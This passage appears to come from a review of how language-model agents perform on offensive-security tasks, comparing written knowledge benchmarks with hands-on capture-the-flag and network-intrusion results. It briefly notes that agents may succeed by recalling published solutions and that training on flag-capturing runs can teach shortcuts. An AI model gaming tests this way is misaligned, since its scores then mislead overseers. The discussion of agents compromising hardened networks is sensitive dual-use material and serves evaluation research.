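Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, looked at how agents actually go wrong. They tested six systems, including GPT-4, Claude and PentestGPT, on practice machines. Three kinds of failure kept recurring:

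- The systems wrote commands with errors in them, or invented options that didn't exist, and sometimes repeated the mistake after seeing the error message.
- They lost track of what they had done and repeated finished steps.
- They didn't adapt when the target behaved in an unexpected way.

Man-in-the-middle attacks are a good example of the last failure. ChatGPT and Bard could explain this attack in the 2023 CEH study, but all six of these systems failed every time they had to carry it out. Some tried to redirect traffic by sending false address information to machines with fixed address tables, which ignore it. A model can know exactly how an attack works and still not check whether it can work on this network. (The defences were strong enough that a human tester might have failed too.)

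Huang and colleagues then tried five additions to the scaffolds, none of which is a source of security facts: shared memory, messages between agents, more selective tool use, adaptive planning and real-time monitoring. They report that these improved performance considerably, especially on complex tasks.

### Models trained on security text

If agents were held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, training on security text should improve their practical results as well as their quiz scores, but developers of specialised models have mostly measured the quiz scores. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat model that Cisco trained on a large collection of security text. The model beat the standard Llama model of the same size on questions about threat intelligence. None of the 13 benchmarks in the evaluation,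 six of which were about security, required the model to operate a machine.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon et al., 2026) reports average gains of 7–14% for IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models. These gains were also measured on questions and analysis tasks, such as matching a software flaw to its underlying cause. Such analysis is useful to defenders, but the gains don't show whether the models became better at using tools. *Antares* (2026) says that Cisco's security models and others like them can't act on their knowledge in real software because they can't explore code or run commands.

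Training on records of practical work improves practical scores. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on runs in which an agent had captured the flag, using at most two runs per challenge so that easy challenges wouldn't dominate. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), 486 runs were enough to raise scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. The same paper warns that a captured flag doesn't show how the agent got it, so training on such runs could also teach shortcuts.

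*Cyber-Zero* (2025) found a similar average gain, 11.4 points across three sets of challenges, from training on records made without running the challenges. It also tested a model already trained as a software engineering agent, which did worse on the security challenges than the general model it was built on. So practice with tools in one field doesn't automatically carry over to another, which gives some support to the claim that security knowledge is necessary.

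These studies don't directly compare training on security documents with training on records of attacks. A researcher could do so by training one copy of a model on each and testing both copies on the same questions and machines.

### What written tests are good for

Written tests are still worth running, partly because they use few tokens. If each CyberCertBench question takes about 1,000 tokens, including the five examples in the prompt, the whole benchmark takes less than half a million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network used 73 million. A developer could give the questions to every new version of a model and save the hands-on tests for versions that look promising or worrying.

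Written tests have many questions, which makes their scores more precise. With 437 questions and a score near 77%, the 95% confidence interval extends about four points either way. For a model that solves nine of Cybench's 40 puzzles, it extends about 13 points. Written tests are also easier to repeat, since they don't require rebuilding a network or choosing a scaffold.

Written exams can also help locate gaps in an agent's knowledge. When an agent fails to break into a network behind a Fortinet firewall, a developer may not be able to tell from its log whether it lacked a fact, used a tool incorrectly or gave up too soon. The Fortinet NSE questions test the facts separately. If the agent lacks them, the developer can give it the manual, which is much cheaper than retraining the model.

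The best argument for written tests is that many people use models for advice. An administrator who asks which firewall rule takes priority needs a correct answer, whether or not the model could configure the firewall itself. Tann and colleagues' experiment largely tested this kind of help, and ChatGPT did well despite its mediocre Cisco score. But administrators don't usually supply four options to choose from, so the open questions that Ji and colleagues used are a more realistic test of advice. GPT-4o's 51% on those questions is therefore a better guide than its 88% on multiple-choice ones.

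### Old gaps and new models

A gap between knowledge and practice in models from 2023 or 2024 isn't evidence that current models lack practical skill. Papers make the two easy to confuse by repeating old results in the present tense. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* appeared in July 2026, but its main evidence that knowledge doesn't translate into solved challenges comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

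Sanz-Gómez and colleagues went further in October 2025, saying their contest results revealed "a fundamental reasoning threshold that current architectures cannot surpass". Their data did not support a claim about what was possible in principle, and results in 2026 made it look wrong. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation from February 2026 in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones. By December, both Astra models had compromised Zero Energy.

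Some of the old gap between written and hands-on scores also came from how the models were tested. GPT-4 Turbo captured 39 flags with one scaffold and 73 with another on the same 100 challenges. Ji and colleagues also entered their agent in picoCTF 2024, a live contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, where the agent solved 19 of 46 challenges and ranked in the top 24% of nearly 7,000 participants. Anyone who saw only the earlier scaffold's results would have underestimated what was already possible with 2024 models.

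Practical scores can also overstate ability, because agents may remember published solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) told agents not to use pre-trained knowledge of the challenges, and successful attempts fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The instruction may also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for the Zero Energy results, because Zero Energy has no planted route to remember.

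This progress would have been hard to predict from the written scores. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on CyberMetric but solved only one of Cybench's 40 puzzles. A model that answered every question correctly and could also break into a hardened network would score only 11.2 points higher on CyberMetric.
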